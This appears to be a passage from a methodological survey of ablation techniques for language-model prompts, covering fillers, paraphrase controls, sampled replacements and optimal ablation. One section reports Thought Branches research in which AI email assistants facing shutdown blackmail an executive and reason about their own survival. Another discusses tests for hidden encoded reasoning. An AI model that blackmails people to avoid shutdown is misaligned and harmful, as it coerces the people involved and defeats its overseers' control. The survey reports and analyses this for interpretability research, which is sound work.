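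#### What each design can support

The numbers in the two papers don't conflict. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Du and colleagues had used, and two models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The disagreement is over the cause. Liu also ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with several fillers at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
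| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Du and colleagues chose whitespace as filler because it seemed the least distracting option. On this model it was by far the most harmful, lowering the score by 23.1 points, compared with 1.6 for neutral text. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace did no harm.

Their experiments show that essays, whitespace and masked gaps each harm models that can still find the evidence. Length isn't necessarily the shared cause, since essays also add content and long runs of blanks are strange. Liu's experiments show that added length can do almost no harm when a small model has to look up a number. This may not hold for reasoning, because Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, as the paper acknowledges. It is quite possible that 30,000 tokens of neutral prose would hurt a model's arithmetic.

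A single sentence is far shorter than anything in either study. If thousands of neutral tokens do little harm, deleting eight words from the refund prompt is unlikely to matter through length alone. The case for filler is therefore weaker, at least for short sentences, because a badly chosen filler can do more harm than the shortening it corrects. There is more reason to use filler when the ablation removes several pages, or when the text under test sits just before the answer, where distance plausibly matters.

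### Replacing a whole turn with "Acknowledged."

Comparing short filler with length-matched filler can show whether length explains a particular result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, which tests whether a model's earlier replies affect its final answer when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged.", and had the model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

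The replacement also shortened the conversations, which might have caused the gain. So on 264 of them, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On this subset the short version gained 0.069 and the length-matched version 0.068. They conclude that shortening alone doesn't explain the gain, which seems right for the average. But the interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a length effect about half the size of the gain would still fit the data.

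Li and colleagues point out that they matched word counts, not token counts. "Acknowledged." is one word but probably several tokens in most models, so the padded conversations may well have been longer than the originals. They also note how regular the repeated text is. A page of "Acknowledged." is unusual in a conversation, and repeated filler affected Sonnet in the stacking task, which shows that such text can matter. If the odd text harmed some answers and the restored length helped others, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

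The effect varied widely by task and model. The short replacement raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 overall, while the other four models gained. "Acknowledged." also implies that the model has received each request and has so far produced nothing. That could free the model from an early mistake or, in a coding task, deprive it of a useful draft.

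### Borrowed text and headings

Text borrowed from another item doesn't look strange in the prompt, because it comes from the same kind of source and so has the right style, vocabulary and format. But it also has content that bears on the question.

*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tests prompts that give a model a personality. Each prompt contains a target personality profile, a matching life history and a set of social situations. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's answers to a personality questionnaire fit the target. Llama-3.2-3B scored 72.18 with the matching history. With a history written for a different personality, which had the same fields and almost the same number of tokens, it scored 55.73, close to its score with no history.

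The similar scores suggest that shortening the prompt isn't the whole reason a missing history lowers the score, but they don't settle the matter. The borrowed history may contradict the rest of the prompt, and Meng and Chen warn that this interference stops the control from isolating the effect of the history's content. Removing the history might lower the score by shortening the prompt, while the borrowed history might lower it about as much by contradicting the rest. A third version, with a history that fits any personality, would help to separate these effects.

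"The customer has returned nothing in five years" reads naturally in the refund prompt. But if it turns "refuse" into "approve", the clean record may have caused the change, and the mention of nine returns may have had little influence on the original decision. Borrowed text can also hide a real dependence. If the other customer had returned eight items, the model would probably keep refusing, even if the nine returns had caused the original refusal. The sentence about Paris shows another risk. It supported "Berlin" without mentioning Germany, perhaps because it served as a worked example.

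One precaution is to borrow only from unrelated items. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) takes its irrelevant padding from responses to other prompts and keeps only texts with low *embedding similarity* (a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning) to the question. In its tests of a score for useful content, this padding and repeated evidence changed the score only slightly, while new relevant text raised it much more. The filter removes text on the same subject, but it also loses some of the natural fit that made borrowed text attractive.

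The words around a filler also matter. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied months of real conversations between ten people and an AI companion. They gave models the same earlier messages and changed only the label, which was either "earlier messages" or "memories". Models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often under "memories", even when the current message didn't require it.

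Many prompts have labels like this. If the sentence about the nine returns appeared under the heading "Risk factors", a researcher might replace it with filler about repainted walls but keep the heading. The prompt would then list repainted walls as a risk factor, and the model might treat the request as risky because of the heading alone.

### Testing a filler before relying on it

No text is neutral in general, but a filler can be neutral enough for a given prompt and model. The simplest check is to try several kinds of filler. If "refuse" loses about the same amount of probability whether the removed sentence is replaced with an unrelated sentence, a few random words or a stock phrase, the loss probably doesn't come from the peculiarities of any one filler. If only the random words have an effect, their broken grammar is the more likely cause. A more thorough version of this check averages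 the results over many sampled fillers.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested whether long lists of options are hard only because they are long. It padded prompts with irrelevant Korean prose, translated English text, strings of symbols or a meaningless Korean list, placed each filler both before and after the main text, and reported the token counts. Accuracy was mostly stable, which suggests that length was not the main problem, but some models were sensitive to particular fillers, such as the English text. If the experiment had used only one filler, that sensitivity could have been mistaken for an effect of length.

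Researchers should match the filler to the removed sentence in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under test. Two sentences with the same number of words can differ in tokens, since a tokenizer may split "repainted" in two and keep "returned" whole. Whitespace filler is especially likely to cause a mismatch, because many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into a few tokens.

The most informative check is to put the filler where it should do nothing. In the refund prompt, that means replacing the six words about the Tuesday delivery with a six-word version, "The office has repainted its walls." This is a sham edit with filler instead of deletion. Suppose that "refuse" has a probability of 0.90 in the full prompt, 0.60 when filler replaces the nine returns and 0.86 when it replaces the Tuesday line. The drops in log-probability are

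ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41 and ln(0.90 / 0.86) = 0.05

The filler's own effect then looks small compared with the effect being tested. If the sham had lowered the probability to 0.65, a drop of 0.33, the filler could have caused most of the apparent dependence.

However, like the sham deletion of the Tuesday line, this check leaves "This pattern" with its correct antecedent, so it doesn't test what happens when the phrase refers to the walls. Trying more fillers won't help either, because each gives the policy sentence a wrong antecedent, so they may all produce the same misleading result. A better solution is to reword the policy sentence in every version of the prompt, including the original, so that it stands on its own, such as "Section 4 of the returns policy covers repeated returns."

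## What can a paraphrase show, and how does it leak information?

Unlike the sentence about the repainted walls, a paraphrase stays on the subject. If "Since January, this shopper has sent back nine purchases" replaces the target sentence, "This pattern" refers to the returns again, and the prompt is only one word longer than the original. The paraphrase fits so well because it keeps all the information in the target sentence and changes only the wording.

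A paraphrase that keeps the fact is useful as a control. If the answer stays at "refuse" after the rewording but changes to "approve" when the fact is removed, general sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the change. If both edits change the answer about equally often, sensitivity to wording is a good explanation.

A paraphrase fails to remove information to the extent that it keeps the original meaning. The prompt still mentions nine returns, so we expect the model to answer "refuse" whether its decision depends on them entirely or not at all.

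### An early test on written reasoning

Paraphrasing can work as an ablation when the researcher wants to remove the wording itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, on the steps a model writes before it answers. The phrasing or punctuation of those steps might carry useful information that a human reader would miss. If so, rewording the steps should lower accuracy.

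Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A paraphrasing model reworded the beginning of the written reasoning, and the tested model continued from there and answered. To prevent leakage, they hid the question from the paraphrasing model so that it would not steer the text towards the right answer. They also avoided rewording the whole text, because the last steps almost always state the answer and a paraphrase would repeat it.

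Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy on almost all tasks, which is evidence against a hidden code. But the test can only detect such a code on tasks where the reasoning helps. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems, but on the easier of two science sets accuracy was 96% with or without it, so there was almost no benefit for rewording to remove. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader concern that such tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs and not its internal workings.

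### How a rewrite lets the fact through

The information-removing rewrite is an attempt to keep the good fit of a paraphrase while dropping the fact. Suppose the shop wants to remove every sign that this customer has returned things before. These attempts all fail:

| Route | Attempted rewrite | What the model can still gather |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The customer has sent back several items this year. | There were returns. |
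| Implication | The customer has printed many return labels this year. | Parcels probably went back. |
| Presupposition | The customer has stopped returning items this year. | There were returns before. |
| Retained number | The customer has nine notes on file this year. | Something happened nine times. |
| Added detail | The customer has a record that calls for caution. | There is a reason to refuse. |

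Synonyms are the easiest route to spot by eye, but a program that counts shared words can miss them. Researchers who remove private information from documents face the same problem. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) ran patient profiles through a commercial tool that deletes identifiers such as names. They simulated an attacker who uses three known facts about a patient to find the matching record. To measure what the attacker would learn, they split the original profile into individual claims and had a language model judge how much of each claim the cleaned record still revealed. About 74% of the information could still be inferred. A high figure is unsurprising because the tool targets identifiers, not clinical facts, but it shows that removing certain words does little to guarantee that the information is gone.

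Implication is harder to catch because a rewrite can reveal a fact without mentioning it. *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (2017) gives the example of a drug that reveals the disease it treats. Similarly, mentioning a return label reveals that something is being returned.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Stopped returning" presupposes earlier returns, and adding "not" doesn't remove that information, because "has not stopped returning" presupposes them too.

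Numbers and names survive a paraphrase because a rewriter tends to treat them as harmless detail. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, a gender-only edit turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which leaves a name that suggests a woman. The main edit changes the name too, so a different result could come from either change. As a control, a third edit replaces only the name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha", to measure the reaction to a new name when the patient's gender stays the same.

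The last way a paraphrase can leak information is through the model that writes it. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators checked paraphrases by language models and listed the errors. One model had changed "The family with young kids needed a new roommate" to "The family alongside young kids", so that the children no longer clearly belong to the family. The instructions can also invite additions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) told its paraphrasing model to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which requires adding words.

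In the refund case, a rewriter given the whole prompt may borrow from the policy sentence and produce something like "a record that calls for caution". Giving it only the target sentence prevents this, and Lanham and colleagues hid the question for the same reason. But the rewriter then lacks the later sentence that says "This pattern", so its paraphrase may leave that phrase with nothing to refer to.

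### Checking and correcting a rewrite

Automatic checks of meaning are unreliable. *SPARTA* (2025) used a language model to judge paraphrases and found that the usual definition of a paraphrase, another expression of the same meaning, was too broad for the purpose. The model also often missed changes in capitalization and final punctuation. *SPARTA* addressed these problems with a stricter prompt, a rule that caught those changes, and a minimum embedding similarity of 0.825. Such a threshold suits paraphrases better than rewrites meant to remove information. Those rewrites should resemble the original in everything except one fact, and replacing "nine" with "some" might change the similarity too little to detect.

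A more direct check is to give a model the rewritten sentence alone and ask, "Has this customer returned anything before?" If it answers "yes", the rewrite leaks. A second question can check a fact that should have survived, such as whether the sentence still concerns a customer of the shop. These questions test only the rewritten sentence, and the rest of the prompt can also reveal the removed fact.

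Even a rewrite that passes may differ from the original in grammar or tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured what this does to *reward models*, which score answers and guide the training of language models. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant, or the reverse. The first letter should make no difference to the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the errors without being asked:

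| Version of one review | First letter | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | vowel | many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | consonant | none | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | vowel | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the two rewrites:

effect = score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

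Both texts have now passed through the same rewriter, so the unrequested changes it makes cancel out. The method provably gives the right average if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute under test.

For the refund prompt, the first rewrite would remove the returns and the second would restore them. We would have to tell the rewriter what to restore, because it should not be able to infer this from the first rewrite. The first assumption is also less likely to hold here than for first letters. Removing a fact tends to make a sentence vaguer and restoring it makes it more specific, so the rewriter may well make different side changes in the two directions.

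### Why the wording needs a control of its own

Even a good rewrite is a compound treatment. Write f(a, w) for the model's answer when the fact has value a and the prompt expresses it in wording w. An ablation compares f(a, w) with f(a′, w′). Crediting the whole difference to the fact requires that

f(a, w) = f(a, w′) for any two wordings w and w′ of the same fact.

Epidemiologists call this condition *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes it as the assumption that an exposure has the same effect on a person however the person came to be exposed. Yang and colleagues argue that prompts violate it. A paraphrase tests the equation because it changes w and keeps a. If the paraphrase is faithful and the answer changes by more than sampling noise, the equation is false for that prompt.

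Some epidemiologists think their field has taken this demand too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that a strict version would stop researchers from calling obesity a cause of death, because preventing obesity is a compound treatment. It would also stop the shop from asking whether the nine returns matter. Yang and colleagues allow such questions but require the targeted edit to have a larger effect than a paraphrase, which they compare to a placebo.

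### The comparison on MedQA

Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with paraphrases on questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. They kept 919 patient descriptions with a question about diagnosis and left out cases where gender is clinically relevant. In one version of each description, they swapped all gendered terms. In the other, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap had. The swaps and the paraphrases changed almost the same number of answers.

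| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | Divergence, gender swap | Divergence, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.041 | 0.032 |

For the smaller model, this comes to about 137 changed answers after the swap and 130 after the paraphrase. To test the difference in flip rates, Yang and colleagues randomly drew 919 cases from the original 919, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both rates, repeating this 10,000 times. In 27% of the draws, the swap caused no more flips than the paraphrase, so the difference could easily be chance.

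For the larger model the corresponding figure was 3.8%, and the difference in divergence was also significant (p = 0.016). So gender did affect the larger model's output beyond the effect of rewording, but only by 1.4 percentage points. Without the control, its 7.4% would have looked like a much larger gender effect.

### Matching the size of the edit

A fair comparison needs paraphrases that change about as much text as the targeted edit, because larger rewordings can flip more answers. Yang and colleagues reworded 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B three yes-or-no questions about them. As the edits grew, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed resources such as laboratory tests,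 a question to which the model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases.

A gender swap that changes 2% of the tokens would therefore look harmless when compared with a paraphrase that changes 40%, and a long targeted edit would look more influential than it is when compared with a light paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues measure how much a paraphrase changes the text by counting the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the original. The paraphrasing model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it fails, they take the closest attempt below the target. For targets of up to 5%, 153 of 157 paraphrases matched their target. In one description of 58 tokens, the only change was from "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

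For targets above 20%, only 43 of 196 matched, and the printed example shows that a long paraphrase can also introduce new details. A patient asks about arms that sometimes hurt after a sneeze. In the long paraphrase, the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", and the patient asks whether to "consider this urgent". Neither detail is in the original, and the second could plausibly change advice about visiting a clinic. When the target is several times the length of the original, the rewriter has to add content to fill the space, and the paraphrase begins to resemble a targeted edit.

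### MedPerturb and the fixed sentence

The 100 descriptions come from the MedPerturb dataset. MedPerturb had reported that changes of gender and style influence language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated this analysis with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamations). Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests against matched paraphrases.

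Only five tests reached significance after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, that model's flip rate was 17 percentage points higher with the colourful-language edit than with its paraphrase. Neither gender edit caused more flips than the paraphrases on any question for either model.

Yang and colleagues also used a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." before the description. Against this baseline, colourful language showed an excess of 26 points on the home question for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, compared with 17 and 2 against the matched paraphrase. Uncertain language also produced significant results against the fixed sentence. But both style edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the description contained, far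 more than one added sentence does. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the apparent effect to that mismatch. The gender edits, which change few tokens, didn't exceed this baseline either.

In a third comparison, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers each to the edited and unchanged prompts, to see whether an edit changed the answers more than random sampling does. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this test, but 12 of those had not shown a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the model's reaction to wording may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. Still, a researcher who only checks for sampling noise will probably credit many edits with effects that a paraphrase would also have.

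### Can the test find a real effect?

A test that rejects nearly everything could be too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore swapped the gender terms again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than with the paraphrases. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older. This changed the answers almost no more than the paraphrases did, though one of the five measures on the smaller model fell just below the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046).

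These controls are easy to pass, because an effect near 100% would be hard to miss. Their experiment on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, is more demanding. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the subject of each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse, and swapped the subject's gender. Instead of just counting flips, they fitted

Δ = β · d + ε

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" relative to the baseline prompt, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is whatever the swap doesn't explain. The coefficient β was −0.49 for the model with 32 billion parameters and −0.52 for the one with 8 billion. Making a subject female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about

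exp(−0.49) = 0.61

The effect was highly significant against both baselines, but on the larger model the swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase. Most biographies made the profession so obvious that a shift of half a unit didn't change the answer. So the test can detect a small effect, at least with thousands of cases and a measure that records direction.

### Why a null result doesn't show that the effect is absent

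Most of the null results come from far fewer cases. Even the MedQA pilot, with 919 cases, does not rule out a modest effect. Its p-value for the smaller model implies that the difference of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true excess of three points would still fit the data. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess of flips was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (p = 0.093), although the shift in log-odds was still clear.

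The baseline may also be too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical description is sure to preserve its meaning, since a small change can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Some paraphrase flips would then be reasonable responses to new information. If this explained a third of the 14.1% on MedQA, the reaction to wording alone would be 9.4%, well below the 14.9% for gender. A baseline that is too high makes the test conservative, so a significant excess over it is more convincing, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of no effect.

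Direction matters too. Imagine that the shop tests 200 refund requests:

| Edit | "Refuse" to "approve" | "Approve" to "refuse" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-removing rewrite | 30 | 0 | 15% |
| Paraphrase | 15 | 15 | 15% |

The rewrite has the same flip rate as the baseline, but only the rewrite's flips consistently favour the customer, as we would expect if the returns had counted against people.

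This may bear on what Yang and colleagues found with DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people. They used 70 scenarios and compared 14 changes of age, race or gender with a white, 60-year-old man. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases. However, the five measures don't record whether an answer moved towards "yes" or "no", so they could miss a steady push in one direction if the paraphrases caused equally large movements both ways. Yang and colleagues call the effects indistinguishable from those of a paraphrase, which is a weaker claim than that race has no effect on the model's answers.

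Paraphrases can also shift a model's answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, a study of pain treatment, with GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference in the probability of denying treatment, and in four of those five the matched paraphrase had a significant effect too. That casts doubt on the demographic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because two significant effects can differ in size. All 28 paraphrase comparisons were significant before correction for multiple tests. Since the test detects a shift in the average, the paraphrases must have tended to move the probability one way, perhaps because the rewriter has its own style. For the refund test, it would therefore help to have the same model write both the version with the nine returns and the version without them.

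## Can many sampled replacements take the place of one chosen filler?

A filler or a rewrite is only one of many texts that could stand in the target sentence's place, and another choice might have given another result. To depend less on that choice, a researcher can draw many replacements from a distribution and average the model's outputs. If q(r) is the probability of drawing replacement r, the average probability of "refuse" is

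p̄ = Σ q(r) · p("refuse" | prompt with r in place of the target sentence)

Suppose that "refuse" has a probability of 0.90 in the full prompt, and that the shop draws from three unrelated sentences with equal probability:

| Replacement | Probability of "refuse" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The office has repainted its walls this year. | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| The town has opened a second library nearby. | 0.70 | 0.25 |
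| The manager has taken up rowing this spring. | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The average is

p̄ = (0.62 + 0.70 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.60

and the drop is ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41. With a single filler, the shop could have reported anything from 0.25 to 0.63. The standard error of the average is about 0.06 with three fillers and would be about 0.02 with thirty that varied as much. More draws don't correct the wrong antecedent that every filler gives "This pattern", though.

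Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied this idea to single words in text classifiers. They took replacements from BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words, and used its probabilities as the weights q(r). In one example, a classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding marker lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "not" lowered it to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it moves the average by 0.001. Over 500 reviews, words with no sentiment got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding marker.

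### Replacements that fit tend to restore the sentence

BERT's replacements are plausible because it predicts them from the surrounding text, but that text is often enough to recover the original word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT's first guess was the original word 49 to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The classifier's average output across the replacements was therefore almost identical to its original output, and "hot" scored close to zero. The score was still close to zero after Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer, so it was not evidence of what the classifier used.

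The same arithmetic applies to sentences. If a share c of the draws restores the content and the rest remove it, the measured drop in probability is

p(full) − p̄ = (1 − c) · (p(full) − p(without))

With p(full) = 0.90, p(without) = 0.50 and c = 0.6, a true drop of 0.40 shrinks to 0.16. In the refund prompt, a language model is unlikely to guess the number nine, but its replacements can shrink the drop without it. Most replacements that fit well before "This pattern falls under section 4 of the returns policy" would mention repeated returns.

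Pham and colleagues considered excluding the original word from the draw. For a word like "hot", all the other candidates together have a probability near zero, so the draw produces phrases like "compressed air balloons" and the input is off-distribution again. Drawing sentences without regard to the prompt, as in the table of three fillers, avoids restoring the original content but produces incoherent text. The more the surrounding text determines the missing content, the worse this dilemma is. If the shop rewords the policy sentence so that it stands on its own, many harmless sentences fit the gap and few mention returns.

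Replacements that fit the context must also repair enough damage to justify the extra computation. Pham and colleagues compared the averaging method with plain deletion of single words and found no evidence that averaging was better. When they removed the 10% of words that each method scored highest and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 74.6% with deletion and 76.2% with averaging, so deletion had picked slightly more important words. Five similar comparisons showed no significant difference. Hase and colleagues, discussed in the next section, also got poor results from averaging over sampled tokens.

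Pham and colleagues point out that deleting one word lowers a classifier's accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. Another explanation method, LIME, removes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. With LIME, filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions did slightly improve the scores in the retraining tests, but it did not bring the explanations closer to the words that people had marked as important. Removing a sentence probably falls between these two cases.

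### Resampling a model's own reasoning

One way out of the dilemma is to sample replacements that fit, check each one for the removed content, and keep only those without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this in *Thought Branches* (2025) with the reasoning that models write before they act. In their main scenario, a company is about to wipe its AI email assistant, and the assistant finds messages showing that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Their reasoning often includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival", and the researchers wanted to know whether such sentences contribute to the decision to blackmail.

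They collected 20 passages of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence, they cut the passage just before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The basic importance of a sentence S is

importance(S) = KL(responses when the new sentence differs from S ‖ responses with S)

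where "differs" means that the embedding similarity between the two sentences is below the median.

Even after "My primary goal is survival" is replaced, the model may write much the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity was above the median, they resampled from that point and searched again. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds its content survived. They then recalculated importance using only the runs in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembled the original.

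Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their recalculated importance was also negligible, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a shift of two to four percentage points in an outcome that is otherwise fifty-fifty. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, scored higher. Under the basic measure, all kinds of sentence had roughly equal importance, so checking for returning content changed the result substantially.

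Keeping only the runs where the content stayed away can bias the scores, because the later reasoning also affects the response. A run that never returns to the idea of a threat is unlikely to end in one, whatever the effect of the sentence under test. This selection may account for part of the high score for planning sentences. It is less likely to explain the low score for self-preservation sentences, since it would tend to raise that score if such sentences usually accompany blackmail. The similarity threshold is a bigger concern there, because a run that restates self-preservation in words the embedding rates as different is counted as free of that content and pulls the score towards zero. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since they examined only the models' text, mostly in one scenario.

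#### Text the model would have written itself

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the origin of a replacement matters. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or another reason to pause. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different passage mostly changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model had generated at the exact point of insertion had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had been inserted in 11% of cases with these sentences and in 25 to 28% with the others.

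A replacement that does not fit can therefore make text look less influential than it is. But this did not hold on maths problems, where the model ignored its own resampled sentences in 32% of cases and handwritten ones in 9%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a change of strategy does.

### What carries over to a prompt

The check for returning content also applies to sampled replacements. A shop can discard every draw that lets a reader infer earlier returns, and report how many it discarded. If 18 out of 20 draws fail, the rest of the prompt largely gives the content away, and the two that pass are probably odd sentences.

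The resilience score is harder to apply to prompts. When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence, the model rewrote everything after it, so the later text could change to fit. In a prompt, the text after the replaced sentence stays the same, so resampling that sentence can't remove the hint in "This pattern". The closest equivalent would be to let the refund assistant reason before it answers and count how often it infers a history of returns that the prompt no longer mentions.

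When the removed sentence comes from the model's own reasoning, the model's probabilities are the right source of alternatives because they produced the original. But the model didn't write the refund request, so here its probabilities only estimate what a shop's records look like. The shop could do better by drawing the corresponding sentence from other customers' requests in its files, so that q(r) reflects how often each history really occurs. The average then shows how the model would treat this jacket given only what is typical of customers. That is a useful comparison, but it doesn't show what happens when the prompt contains no return history, because some of those customers will also have returned nine items. Replacement text written by a person is not a defect here either, since people write most refund requests themselves.

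### Choosing the replacement that does least harm

Averaging treats a harmful filler and a harmless one as equally good evidence. Li and Janson take a different approach to the parts inside a model, such as a single attention head. Researchers test such a part by replacing its output with zero, its mean output, or its output on another input chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and the other choices can mislead it too.

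Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which such a replacement does damage. *Deletion*, in their sense, is the loss of information that the model needed. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the other parts convey. If two replacements both remove all the information and one does more harm, the missing information can't explain the extra harm. They therefore look for the constant a* that does the least:

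a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), the average loss over all inputs when a replaces the part's output

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the intact one. The proof that no other uninformative replacement does better is short. A method that draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss equal to a weighted average of values of g. An average can't be lower than the smallest possible value, so

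g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)]

for any random replacement A. Li and Janson attribute all of the difference to spoofing.

They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median part of the model, replacing its output with the optimal constant caused 17.7% as much loss as replacing it with outputs from random other inputs, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 11.1% as much as using zero. By their argument, more than four fifths of the typical effect of random replacement came from misleading values. Sampling many replacements doesn't help, because the harms from misleading values don't cancel out.

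Li and Janson also tried the method on the input itself. In prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they altered the internal codes for the subject's tokens. GPT-2-XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6% with the intact prompt, 12.3% when they added random noise to those codes, and 8.7% when they replaced them with a trained constant. The noise reduced the probability less, but it was added to the original codes and so preserved some of their information. A small reduction counts in a replacement's favor only if the replacement contains nothing from the original.

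Choosing the filler with the smallest drop on the refund prompt alone would select a sentence about eight returns, which would hide the model's dependence on the returns. Li and Janson's constant can't be fitted to one prompt in this way because it has to be the same for every input. A shop could follow them by choosing the one sentence that does the least harm across 100 refund requests and measuring its effect on 100 others. But if the model refuses most requests, the chosen sentence may be one that encourages refusal, which would understate the effect on any request that the model had refused because of the returns.

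Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a part that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value. This seems especially likely for sentences, since a sentence about a customer nearly always asserts something, while an internal value can lie halfway between two others.

### Averaging over removal methods

Instead of choosing between deletion and filler, a researcher might use both and average the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, where they tested methods that give each word or image region a weight for its influence on a prediction. Their test removes the feature with the largest weight and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction implied by the weight's sign. If removing a feature with a positive weight raises the confidence, that counts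 as a violation. They removed features by cutting them out, by blocking attention to them, and by replacing them with a mask marker or, for images, with zeros.

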